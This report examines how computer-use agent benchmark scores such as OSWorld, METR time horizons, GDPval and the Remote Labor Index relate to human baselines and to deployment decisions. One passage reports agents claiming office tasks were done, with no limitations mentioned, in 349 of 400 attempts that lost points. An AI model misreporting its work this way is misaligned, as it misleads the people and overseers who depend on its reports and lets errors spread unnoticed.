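# Mapping AI agent benchmark results to human-equivalent competence for deployment decisions

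## Computer-use benchmarks and the decisions that rest on them

A computer-use agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it operate a computer towards a goal. It receives screenshots and outputs clicks, keystrokes or, in some versions, short programs. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. People use them to fill in forms, edit spreadsheets, sort files and look things up on websites.

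Researchers measure how well agents do such work with computer-use benchmarks. Each is a fixed set of tasks on a desktop, website or phone interface, with a method for grading whether an agent completed them. Developers publish their results when they release a model, often beside the score of a group of people on the same tasks, and they tend to describe the product in terms that go well beyond the score. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model of that name, OpenAI credits it with handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Getting from a benchmark score to a description like that takes several inferences, and anyone deciding where an agent may work depends on all of them.

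### One task, from instruction to grade

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong maintains OSWorld, the best-known computer-use benchmark. Each task runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and applications. In one task, the agent must copy a screenshot called 1.png from the desktop into a document, at the cursor's position.

Before the agent starts, a script has to put the machine into the right state. For the screenshot task, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a script that opens the document in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, and presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer is still loading when the script presses the keys, the cursor ends up in the wrong place and the task is spoiled before the agent does anything.

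Then the agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. A sensible route would be to open Writer's Insert menu, choose the image command, find the file and confirm. The model outputs one action, such as a click at particular coordinates. The software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) grades each task at the end. The environment does any necessary post-processing, retrieves the relevant files from the machine and runs an evaluation function on them. For document tasks, this function can compare the agent's file with a reference copy that the benchmark's makers prepared. The score depends on the result rather than the route, so an agent that drags the picture in with the mouse can earn the same mark as one that uses the menu. An agent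 that makes thirty reasonable clicks without placing the picture earns nothing.

The harness is the software, tools, step limit and prompts through which a model takes the benchmark, and it affects the score a good deal. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an agent company's copy of the official results, shows the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing 42.9% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Tools matter as well. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. When the firm took away the browser and let the models run code on the files, the top scores rose by two or three points and an attempt cost a half to a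 third as much. A result therefore describes a model and its harness together, which is why "agent" covers both.

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed a task. The simplest graders check only the final state of the machine. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a spreadsheet lacks a total for June, and the grader opens the saved file to check that the right cell shows 200 and that no other cell has changed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) grades in more detail, dividing over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and using language models to judge whether the agent met each one along the way. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

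Computer-use results can be reported as a success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes in full, or as a partial score, which is the average share of each task's checkpoints it satisfies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts a task as complete only when every checkpoint passes. Under that rule, an agent that satisfied 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a success rate of zero.

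### The main benchmarks and their scores

WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, is older than OSWorld and confines the agent to a browser. It uses working imitations of familiar kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing service, so that every agent is tested on the same pages. It has 812 tasks, but Xie and colleagues count only 241 templates. Two tasks from the same template may differ only in a product name or a date.

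OSWorld followed in April 2024 and covers the whole desktop. Its 369 tasks involve office programs, an image editor, a media player, email, a code editor and a web browser, sometimes two or more at once. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and can fail because of network problems unrelated to the agent. The makers allow testers to leave those eight out, and the usual run has 361 tasks. A person typically needs about two minutes per task.

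Over fifteen months of use, people reported roughly 300 problems with OSWorld. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some graders rejected correct work. About ten people spent two months on repairs, and XLANG Lab released the repaired benchmark as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. They mostly changed the graders rather than the task descriptions, so that new scores would stay roughly comparable with old ones. The lab also began running other people's agents on its own cloud machines, because testers had been using private copies, some with altered tasks, and their scores could not be compared.

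Scores have risen quickly since 2024, when the best model that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks and their human participants completed about 72.4%. By July 2025 the leading system on OSWorld-Verified had reached 60.76%. In August 2026 Yutori listed Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, and an Intelligence Indeed agent that can also act by writing code at 90.2%.

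By then XLANG Lab had decided that such figures overstated what agents could do, because the tasks were short and rarely involved more than one or two applications. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced those tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as the originals. In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read a guide to the rules, work through an old-fashioned reimbursement portal, pick the correct amount out of messy receipts, and trace the purchases through an email account and a bank's website. It must also think to look in an earlier report for the employee's details. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so the agent should stop and ask. A second AI model plays the user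 and answers from a fixed set of facts.

*OSWorld 2.0* runs on 31 websites hosted by its makers, which protects it from the changes that damaged its predecessor. Its graders check the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most checks are ordinary code, but a language model decides the rest, such as whether an email suits the occasion. The model's judgements account for 11.53% of the total score.

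At the June 2026 release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows, with a partial score of 54.8%. Newer models do much better. The leaderboard of Steel.dev, a company that supplies browsers for agents, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a success rate of 41.7%, though Anthropic obtained those figures using tasks and grading it had modified. On the benchmark's offline part, GPT-6 Astra has a partial score of 72.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol 70.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 69.2%, all from the developers' own runs. Speed has improved too. In a simulation of response times, OpenAI puts Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored lower.

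The harness can change how models rank on tasks this long. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 at a limit of 150 steps, but 49.5% and 49.1% at 500 steps. This is partly because GPT-5.5 could send several actions per step, while Opus in these runs could send only one.

### Who has to decide

A manager who lets an agent tidy a spreadsheet takes a small risk and can check the result. Where mistakes could hurt clients or the public, institutions also have decisions to make. A licensing body decides whether to permit an applicant to do work that the law otherwise forbids, a certifier decides whether a product or organisation meets a written standard, and an insurer decides whether to cover the losses an agent may cause, and at what price.

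A benchmark score answers none of these questions directly, because none of them is about benchmark tasks. The score can still serve as evidence, provided that somebody can say how it bears on the decision. Set out in full, the usual reasoning runs like this:

1. The agent matches or beats the human score on the benchmark.
2. An equal score means equal competence, in some stated sense of competence.
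3. The score records real successes.
4. Success on the benchmark's tasks predicts success in the job.
5. The agent's failures are as rare and as cheap as a person's.

Therefore the agent may be deployed wherever a competent person would be.

### Validating an interpretation

Writing the steps out like this follows Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement who published *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* in 1992. Kane built on the psychologist Lee Cronbach's 1971 argument that one validates an interpretation of test scores, not the test itself, although people commonly speak of a valid test. Kane's method is to state every inference that leads from the performance to the conclusion and on to the decision, then collect evidence for each, with most effort on the doubtful ones. On this view, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation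 and use of a score.

Kane's example was an algebra test that a college uses to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. Even if the test measures algebra very well, the placements could be bad for reasons that work on the test questions would not reveal, such as a remedial course that fails to teach what calculus requires.

Kane later described the inferences that most uses of a test involve. Scoring converts what the candidate did into a number. Generalisation goes from the tasks on the test to similar tasks, extrapolation goes from those to performance outside the test, and a final inference leads to the decision. In the argument about agents, premise 3 concerns scoring, premise 4 covers generalisation and extrapolation, and premise 5 concerns the decision. Premises 1 and 2 have no close counterpart in an ordinary examination with a fixed pass mark, and are included because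 the claim about agents compares them with people.

Suppose a firm wants Claude Opus 5 to file its staff's expense claims without supervision, and cites the model's 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. Premise 1 seems true, since 83.4% is higher than 72.4%. For premise 2, the firm would have to define "competent", perhaps as being as accurate as its present clerk, or as good at noticing when something is wrong. Premise 3 depends on the graders, and the 300 reported problems are reason enough to check the graders.

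Premise 4 is the doubtful one for this firm. The tasks behind the 83.4% take a person about two minutes, but an expense claim can take far longer. On OSWorld 2.0, which includes such a claim, the same model completed 31.43% of workflows in a run that Steel.dev attributes to Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark. The two figures come from different tasks, and those in OSWorld 2.0 are much closer to the job the firm has in mind.

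Premise 5 needs a different kind of evidence, because a success rate counts failures but doesn't measure how serious they are. A clerk who cannot find a receipt will usually say so, but in Artificial Analysis's office tests, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitations in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points. Unreported errors can spread into later work before anyone corrects them.

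The argument for deployment needs all of its premises to be true. Even a wide lead over the human score does not support deployment if the grader passes unfinished work, or if the grader is perfect but the tasks have little to do with the job. When a premise is false, this argument fails, but the agent may still be competent, and better evidence might still justify deploying it.

The argument also depends on how the firm uses the agent. If an employee reviews every claim before it goes in, the firm can tolerate more failures by the agent, so premise 5 is easier to meet. But the argument then depends on a new premise, that the employee will catch the mistakes, which neither OSWorld nor its successor tests.

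## The human baseline: who was tested and what "above human" means

The argument for deployment starts with the premise that the agent matches or beats the human score. On OSWorld that score is 72.36%, and developers have compared their agents with it since 2024. A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, so it is hard to interpret without knowing who the people were and how they worked.

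### The students behind 72.36%

In *OSWorld*, Xie and colleagues describe their participants in one sentence, as college students majoring in computer science who had basic software skills and had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and use programs such as LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the email program Thunderbird. The students' unfamiliarity with the software matters a good deal, because even someone who had used Microsoft Word for years might have had to search for the right menu.

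The median task took 111.94 seconds, and many took fifteen minutes or more. Xie and colleagues do not report how many students took part, whether they had a time limit or whether they could look things up online. *OSWorld* gives the number of tasks for each application and the human success rate on each, and multiplying the two produces a whole number of successes every time, such as 29 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, 7 of 15 Thunderbird tasks and 74 of 101 tasks that involve several applications. The total is 267 of 369, or 72.36%. The baseline therefore seems to rest on one scored result per task, with no measure of how much the score would change with a different student.

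Students completed 84.91% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of those that took longer. The 115 tasks in the longest group accounted for 58 of the students' 102 failures. These figures may exaggerate the effect of length, because Xie and colleagues grouped the tasks by how long people needed, and people take longer when they are lost.

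The paper doesn't break down why people failed. It does note that they often made careless errors in repetitive work, such as copying, pasting and editing spreadsheets in bulk, and struggled with tasks that suit typed commands, such as forcing a frozen program to close. Thirty of the tasks are also impossible by design because the software cannot do what is requested. The right response is to say so, but that is hard to judge for someone using the program for the first time. Some correct work may also have been marked as failed, since a faulty grader can reject a person's correct work as easily as an agent's.

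### Two human scores for WebArena

WebArena reports a human score of 78.24%. The score comes from five computer science graduate students, who were given one task from each of 170 templates and spent 110 seconds per task on average. About half the failures were slips, such as giving a journey's distance when the task asked for its duration, or filling in only part of a form. The rest were more serious errors.

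Xie and colleagues also had people attempt 100 WebArena tasks, using the same set-up as for their own benchmark. The score was 88%, with a median time of 35.38 seconds. WebArena therefore has two human scores almost ten points apart, from people with much the same background. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap, because taking one task per template gives every template equal weight, whereas a random sample would favour the templates with the most tasks. An agent that completed 83% of WebArena would be above the human score in one study and below it in the other.

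### An old human score on a repaired benchmark

When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, it cited a human score of about 72% "from our original study" instead of publishing a new one. Developers were still quoting that 2024 figure in March 2026. Human comparisons on OSWorld-Verified therefore use agents' scores on the repaired tasks and students' scores on the unrepaired ones.

The repairs would probably have raised the students' score too, because the new graders accept more of the correct answers. A few repairs could have lowered it, for example where the lab tightened a loose instruction. The size of the effect is unknown, but even a small one would matter. If ten of the students' 102 failures became passes, the human score would rise to 75.1%.

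### The first claims to beat people

Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-use agents, announced in December 2025 that its Agent S had outperformed humans on OSWorld, scoring 72.6% against 72.36%. One task is worth 0.27 points, so the lead is less than one task. Simular credits the result largely to Behavior Best-of-N, a method that uses several agents and selects the best among them, an advantage the students apparently lacked.

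In March 2026, at the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported a success rate of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". This is a larger gap, and whether it could be due to chance depends on its standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

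where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. With 75.0% of the usual 361 tasks for the agent and 72.36% of 369 for the students, it comes to about 3.3 points. The gap is only 2.6 points. If the agent and the students were equally good at this kind of task, a gap at least that large in one direction or the other would turn up about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from the agent being about 4 points worse to its being 9 points better. For a 2.6-point gap to clear the usual 95% standard, each side would need to attempt about 2,100 tasks.

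If the claim covers only these tasks and these students, no statistics are needed to see that 75.0 is more than 72.4. But "human performance" suggests something wider. Once the claim extends to similar tasks, the uncertainty should include chance in which tasks the benchmark's makers chose and which students they recruited. The formula leaves out the variation from which students were recruited, and this can't be added without knowing how many there were, so 3.3 points is probably too low.

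Changing the harness can shift a score by more than the difference OpenAI was promoting. On the same launch page, OpenAI revised the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% because a new setting let the model receive screenshots at their original resolution. That setting moved the model from well below the human score to slightly above it.

Later results don't have this problem. Claude Opus 5, at 83.4%, leads the students by 11 points, which is more than three and a half standard errors. The 2025 repairs would erase that lead only if they turned 41 of the students' 102 failures into passes. Claude Fable 5 and the Intelligence Indeed agent lead by even more. For these systems, premise 1 is very likely true, as long as "the human score" means the score of computer science students using unfamiliar software.

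### Comparing task by task

The calculation above treats the two sides as if they had taken different tests. When an agent and a person attempt the same tasks, it is usually better to compare them task by task. Tasks that both complete, or both fail, say nothing about which is better, so the comparison rests on the tasks where the results differ. If the agent alone completes b tasks and the person alone completes c, out of n tasks in total, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

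√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose the agent completes ten more of 361 tasks than the person does, a lead of 2.8 percentage points. If the agent completes 14 tasks that the person fails, and the person completes 4 that the agent fails, the standard error is 1.2 points and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If those counts are 95 and 85, the standard error is 3.7 points and the same lead is weak evidence that the agent is better. The method helps most when the agent and the person tend to fail on the same tasks.

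Agents and people may not overlap much in the tasks they can do. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that agents failed some tasks that were simple for people, such as removing the highlighting from a document, but did well on tasks they could solve with a typed command. Today's agents are far better, so the pattern may have changed. If it has not, comparing results task by task would help less in deciding whether the agent or the person is better when their overall scores are close. But an employer would learn which jobs the agent fails at and a person does not, which can't be seen from two overall percentages.

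Doing this properly would require a new human study, because the students attempted the original tasks and agents now attempt the repaired ones.

### Changing the people

Claude Opus 5's 83.4% beats the published human baseline of 72%, which reflects one student who is new to the software. The baseline does not include people who use these programs every day, so it cannot show whether the model would beat them. They would presumably score higher than 72%, and there seems to be plenty of room above that. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out a human route through each of the 369 tasks by hand, so people with enough time and preparation can apparently complete nearly all of them.

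A comparison closer to what Simular's agent did would have several people attempt each task and count only the best attempt. The students' results allow a rough estimate, if we assume that students succeed independently of each other at the rates reported for short, medium and long tasks. At least one of two students would then succeed on about 90% of the tasks, and at least one of five on about 99%. These numbers are too high, because some tasks would be too hard for almost everyone and somebody has to recognise which attempt is right. Still, an agent that scores higher than one student could easily score lower than two students combined.

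Repeated attempts help agents in the same way. A customer quoted in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 launch tested the model on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites. It succeeded on 95% at the first attempt and on all of them within three. Either figure might be appropriate, depending on whether a failed first attempt does harm, but it would be unfair to compare the agent's success rate within three attempts with a person's on the first.

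Finally, a single student with time to check the work before handing it in should catch many of the careless errors, though checking would not help a student who could not find the right menu. If checking fixed 41 of the 102 failures, the student would match Claude Opus 5. Checking alone seems unlikely to fix that many, but some of those failures might also disappear with the repaired graders.

The same agent can be above or below human level depending on which people it is compared with and how they are allowed to work.

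### Time, money and tools

A success rate also leaves out how much time and how many steps the agent and the human needed. In 2025, agents were much slower than people. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate should take an ordinary user less than 30 seconds. In another case, the agent succeeded in creating a user account with access to a single folder, but needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes.

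They traced the delay by timing Agent S2, an earlier version of Simular's system, on 37 tasks. The agent asks a large model to plan before each action and to reflect afterward on whether the action worked. These two stages took 75% to 94% of the total time. Both also slowed as a task went on, because each request included the history of all earlier steps, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

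Abhyankar and colleagues compared 16 agents with hand-made routes through the tasks and found that even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on their strictest measure of efficiency. The routes show a sensible way to do each task, so they set a different standard from the 72.36% human success rate. A student new to LibreOffice would also have taken unnecessary steps.

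Agents have become much faster since then. The customer who tested GPT-5.4 on property websites found that it finished sessions about three times as fast as earlier computer-use models and used about 70% fewer tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. On the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's simulated time per task is less than half the time a skilled person typically needs. The comparison is loose because Astra does not complete all of the workflows, but people no longer have such a clear advantage in speed.

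Costs are harder to compare because the human studies did not record what the people's time cost. For agents, the useful figure is the cost per completed task. In April 2024, Xie and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4V, then a leading model, on all of OSWorld using screenshots would cost $100, or about 27 cents per attempt. The model completed about 5% of the tasks, so each success cost more than $5. GPT-5.4 launched at $2.50 per million tokens it reads (input) and $15 per million it writes (output). If an attempt used 400,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, it would cost $1.15, or about $1.53 per success at a 75% success rate. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $1 for a two-minute task, or about $1.38 per success at the students' success rate. The token counts and the wage are invented for illustration, but with plausible numbers the two costs can be similar. In that case,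 a few points of success rate matter less than who has to find and correct the failures.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. An agent that can write code, like Intelligence Indeed's, may finish in seconds an edit that would take a person dozens of clicks. A test of whether the agent is more skilled than a person should compare it with someone who can also write scripts, though an employer choosing between the two may not care how the work gets done.

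### What a better baseline would need

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues published recommendations for human baselines and a checklist, which they used to review 115 existing baselines. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous enough or documented well enough to support claims that a model outperforms people. The table applies their main recommendations to OSWorld.

| Recommendation | OSWorld's human baseline |
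|---|---|
| Decide which population the baseline represents, and recruit people from it | Computer science students new to the software; no account of how they were recruited |
| Test enough people, and say how many | Number of people not given; apparently one result per task |
| Give people and models the same tasks | Students had the original 369; agents now have the repaired versions, usually 361 of them |
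| Match instructions, time, tools and incentives, or report the differences | Completion times given; no details of time limits, pay or permitted help |
| Report the uncertainty, and test whether differences could be chance | A single percentage with no margin of error |
| Publish detailed results | Success rates by application and by length of task |

Who was tested matters most for deployment, because "human" can refer to very different people, even within one announcement. Alongside GPT-5.4's OSWorld result, OpenAI reported that the model matched or exceeded industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons on GDPval, a benchmark of work products from 44 occupations. The people tested on OSWorld, however, were students who had not used the software before. A reader who sees the two results together could easily assume that both comparisons were with experienced workers.

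Xie and colleagues wanted to find out whether people could do the tasks and how far agents lagged behind them, not to certify anyone's competence. They also said that their participants were unfamiliar with the software. With the best agent 60 points behind, an error of even ten points in the human score would not have changed their conclusion. A rough baseline can also stay useful for years as a fixed reference point, because the trend in agents' scores would look the same if the true human figure were 80%. XLANG Lab used the baseline this way in July 2025, when it put the leading system at 84.4% of human capability.

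The defence becomes weaker as agents approach the human mark, because whether they are above or below it then depends on errors that did not matter before. The time required is a better excuse for some benchmarks than for others. Five people attempting all 369 OSWorld tasks, at a generous five minutes per task, would need about 154 hours in total, while Xie and colleagues spent around 1,800 hours building the benchmark. The workflows in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer and would take five people roughly 860 hours, so using fewer people would be more understandable there.

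A firm with one job in mind can more cheaply test the agent against the staff who do that job now. If it wants Claude Opus 5 to file expense claims, it needs to know how well its own clerks file them, with their usual software and their usual time for checking, and has little use for the score of a student who has never filed a claim.

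## Four meanings of human-equivalent competence

If the leading agents do beat the human score on OSWorld, the argument for deployment still depends on premise 2, that an equal score means equal competence in some stated sense. Developers seldom state which sense they mean. A firm told that an agent is as good as a clerk might think that the agent scores as high as a clerk on the same test, can handle tasks as long as a clerk's, produces finished work that a specialist would rate as highly, or could take over the clerk's projects entirely. Researchers measure these four things separately, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

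### Equal score on the same tasks

In this sense, an agent is equivalent to a specified group of people if its success rate on a specified set of tasks is at least as high as theirs under the same grading rules. The best agents have met this standard on OSWorld-Verified, with scores of 83% to 90% against the students' 72.4%.

ARC-AGI-3, a more recent example, consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. It compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people use. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using a harness in which the company changed two settings. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

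That statement needs its last three words because people or agents with very different abilities can score equally when the tasks are too easy. A bookkeeper and a bright ten-year-old might both get full marks on twenty simple additions, but only the bookkeeper would be trusted with the accounts. Similarly, agents that completed most of the short tasks in OSWorld failed most of the long workflows in its successor, *OSWORLD 2.0*.

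### Equal task length

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, although the agent may finish much sooner.

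To get the human durations, METR pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's duration is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

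p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so going from 10 minutes to 20 has the same effect on the odds as going from 10 hours to 20.

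An agent with h = 120 minutes and b = 0.6 has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of about 24 minutes. Setting p(t) to 0.8 makes b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equal to ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task must be about five times shorter than the horizon. The same agent would have a 23% chance at an eight-hour task. If b were 1.2 instead, the 80% point would be 54 minutes. Two agents with the same two-hour horizon can therefore differ by a factor of about two in the length of task that an employer could give them with an 80% chance of success.

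The formula gives 36 seconds at 99% success, but that figure is not a measurement. In a January note from METR (2026), a main contributor to the original paper estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of durations, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The same researcher warns that a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

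#### METR's figures and their uncertainty

Time horizons have grown very fast. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

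METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days, or six and a half months, over the longer period since 2019.

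The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. METR's method treats each human duration as exactly known, though people typically made only about four attempts at a task and some of those failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after three hours has shown that the task takes longer than three hours. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

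METR's tasks are self-contained and its testers have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might need much less time, so even an exact time horizon of one working week would indicate less capability than if METR had timed the person who usually does the job.

#### Task length on a desktop

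METR's tasks are mostly in software and research, unlike most office work. The January note cites a follow-up study that found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. That study is old for this field, but *OSWORLD 2.0* reports results from June 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of workflows that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on workflows that take 137 to 163 minutes, and all scored zero on longer ones.

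If a typical workflow in the shortest group takes 30 minutes and b is again 0.6, a 22% success rate implies a desktop time horizon of about seven minutes, though this estimate is very rough. Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, roughly a hundred times as long. Strict grading explains some of the gap, since a workflow counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. Newer agents complete about twice as many workflows as the best agent in June, so their desktop horizons must be longer too. Still, a firm that relied on the 12-hour figure when deciding whether an agent could file expense claims would have greatly overestimated the agent's ability.

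*OSWORLD 2.0* also casts doubt on whether the time a person needs is the right measure of a desktop task's difficulty. It sorts workflows by how long a skilled person takes and, separately, by the average partial score of five models. Of the workflows that take people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents too. But of those that take people under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The percentages for all the groups fit a total of 108 workflows only if the under-half-hour group contains nine, so the finding about short workflows rests on very few examples.

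The individual cases are still convincing. In one booking task, a promotional window drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but by the time the agent clicks, the window has moved. The difficulty is timing, so making the task shorter would not help.

Duration also does not capture judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents that can handle a week of programming may still be poor at work where no program can check the answer.

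### Equal quality, as judged by professionals

A third way to compare an agent with a person is to show the finished work of both to a specialist who does not know which is which. If specialists prefer the agent's work at least as often as the person's, the agent is equivalent in this sense.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent care clinic. Each task includes the request, any files needed and a professional's finished work, which took about seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's, without being told which is which,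 and decide whether the model's is better, worse or about as good.

GDPval results are usually summarized as the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, at 47.6%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83.0% for GPT-5.4, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The GPT-6 Astra launch tables list other professional benchmarks but not GDPval, perhaps because there was little room left to improve.

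Ties make the result look slightly better than it is. Suppose the model and the professional are equally good and graders call a share T of comparisons a tie. The model wins half of the rest, so its share of wins and ties is

T + (1 − T)/2 = (1 + T)/2

If 20% of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the professional scores 60%, and so does the professional. GPT-5.4's 83.0% is well above this, and would be consistent with equality only if two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. Disagreement between graders, however, would make a model that is clearly ahead look less so, because random disagreement pulls both good and bad models towards an even split. In the original study, two graders agreed about 71% of the time.

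GDPval is therefore good evidence that models can produce documents that professionals like at least as much as a colleague's. It is weaker evidence about the work that comes before the document, because each request is complete and the model gets one attempt. In practice, a clerk preparing an expense claim often has to notice that something is missing and ask for it. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* workflow, an application for a visa document is missing the financial evidence, and the weaker agents submitted it incomplete when they could have asked the user. A specialist who saw only a neatly completed form might not realise that anything was wrong.

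The judgement also depends on what the specialist checks. In another workflow, agents read an engineering drawing and built a support bracket in a design program. The result looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions, so an engineer might have accepted it after comparing pictures but not after measuring it. Automatic graders can check specific details and still miss broader problems. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it against fixed criteria. Passing a program's checks does not guarantee that a colleague would accept the work, so even METR's long software tasks cannot replace a test of quality.

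### Replacing a worker on whole projects

For an employer, equivalence may mean being able to give an agent a project instead of paying a person to do it. The test is then whether the client would accept the result.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index on this idea in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video editing, 3D modelling, game development and data analysis. They kept each client's brief and accompanying files, along with the work the freelancer delivered. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630, although half had taken under 12 hours. Agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

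In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, at 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many failures were basic, such as files that would not open, videos far shorter than the brief required, or a building that changed shape from one picture to the next. Those agents are now more than a year old and far weaker than today's, so the 2.5% figure is a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do. It remains useful as history because the best models were coming close to professionals on GDPval around the same time, which shows that one generation of models could nearly match people on single documents and still be almost useless as replacements on freelance projects.

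The index can also understate how well an agent would do in a particular job. It includes a lot of design and audiovisual work, and an agent that cannot animate a product video might still be excellent at filing expense claims. But the index leaves out projects that need much discussion with the client, so it could overstate how well agents would do in jobs where such discussion matters.

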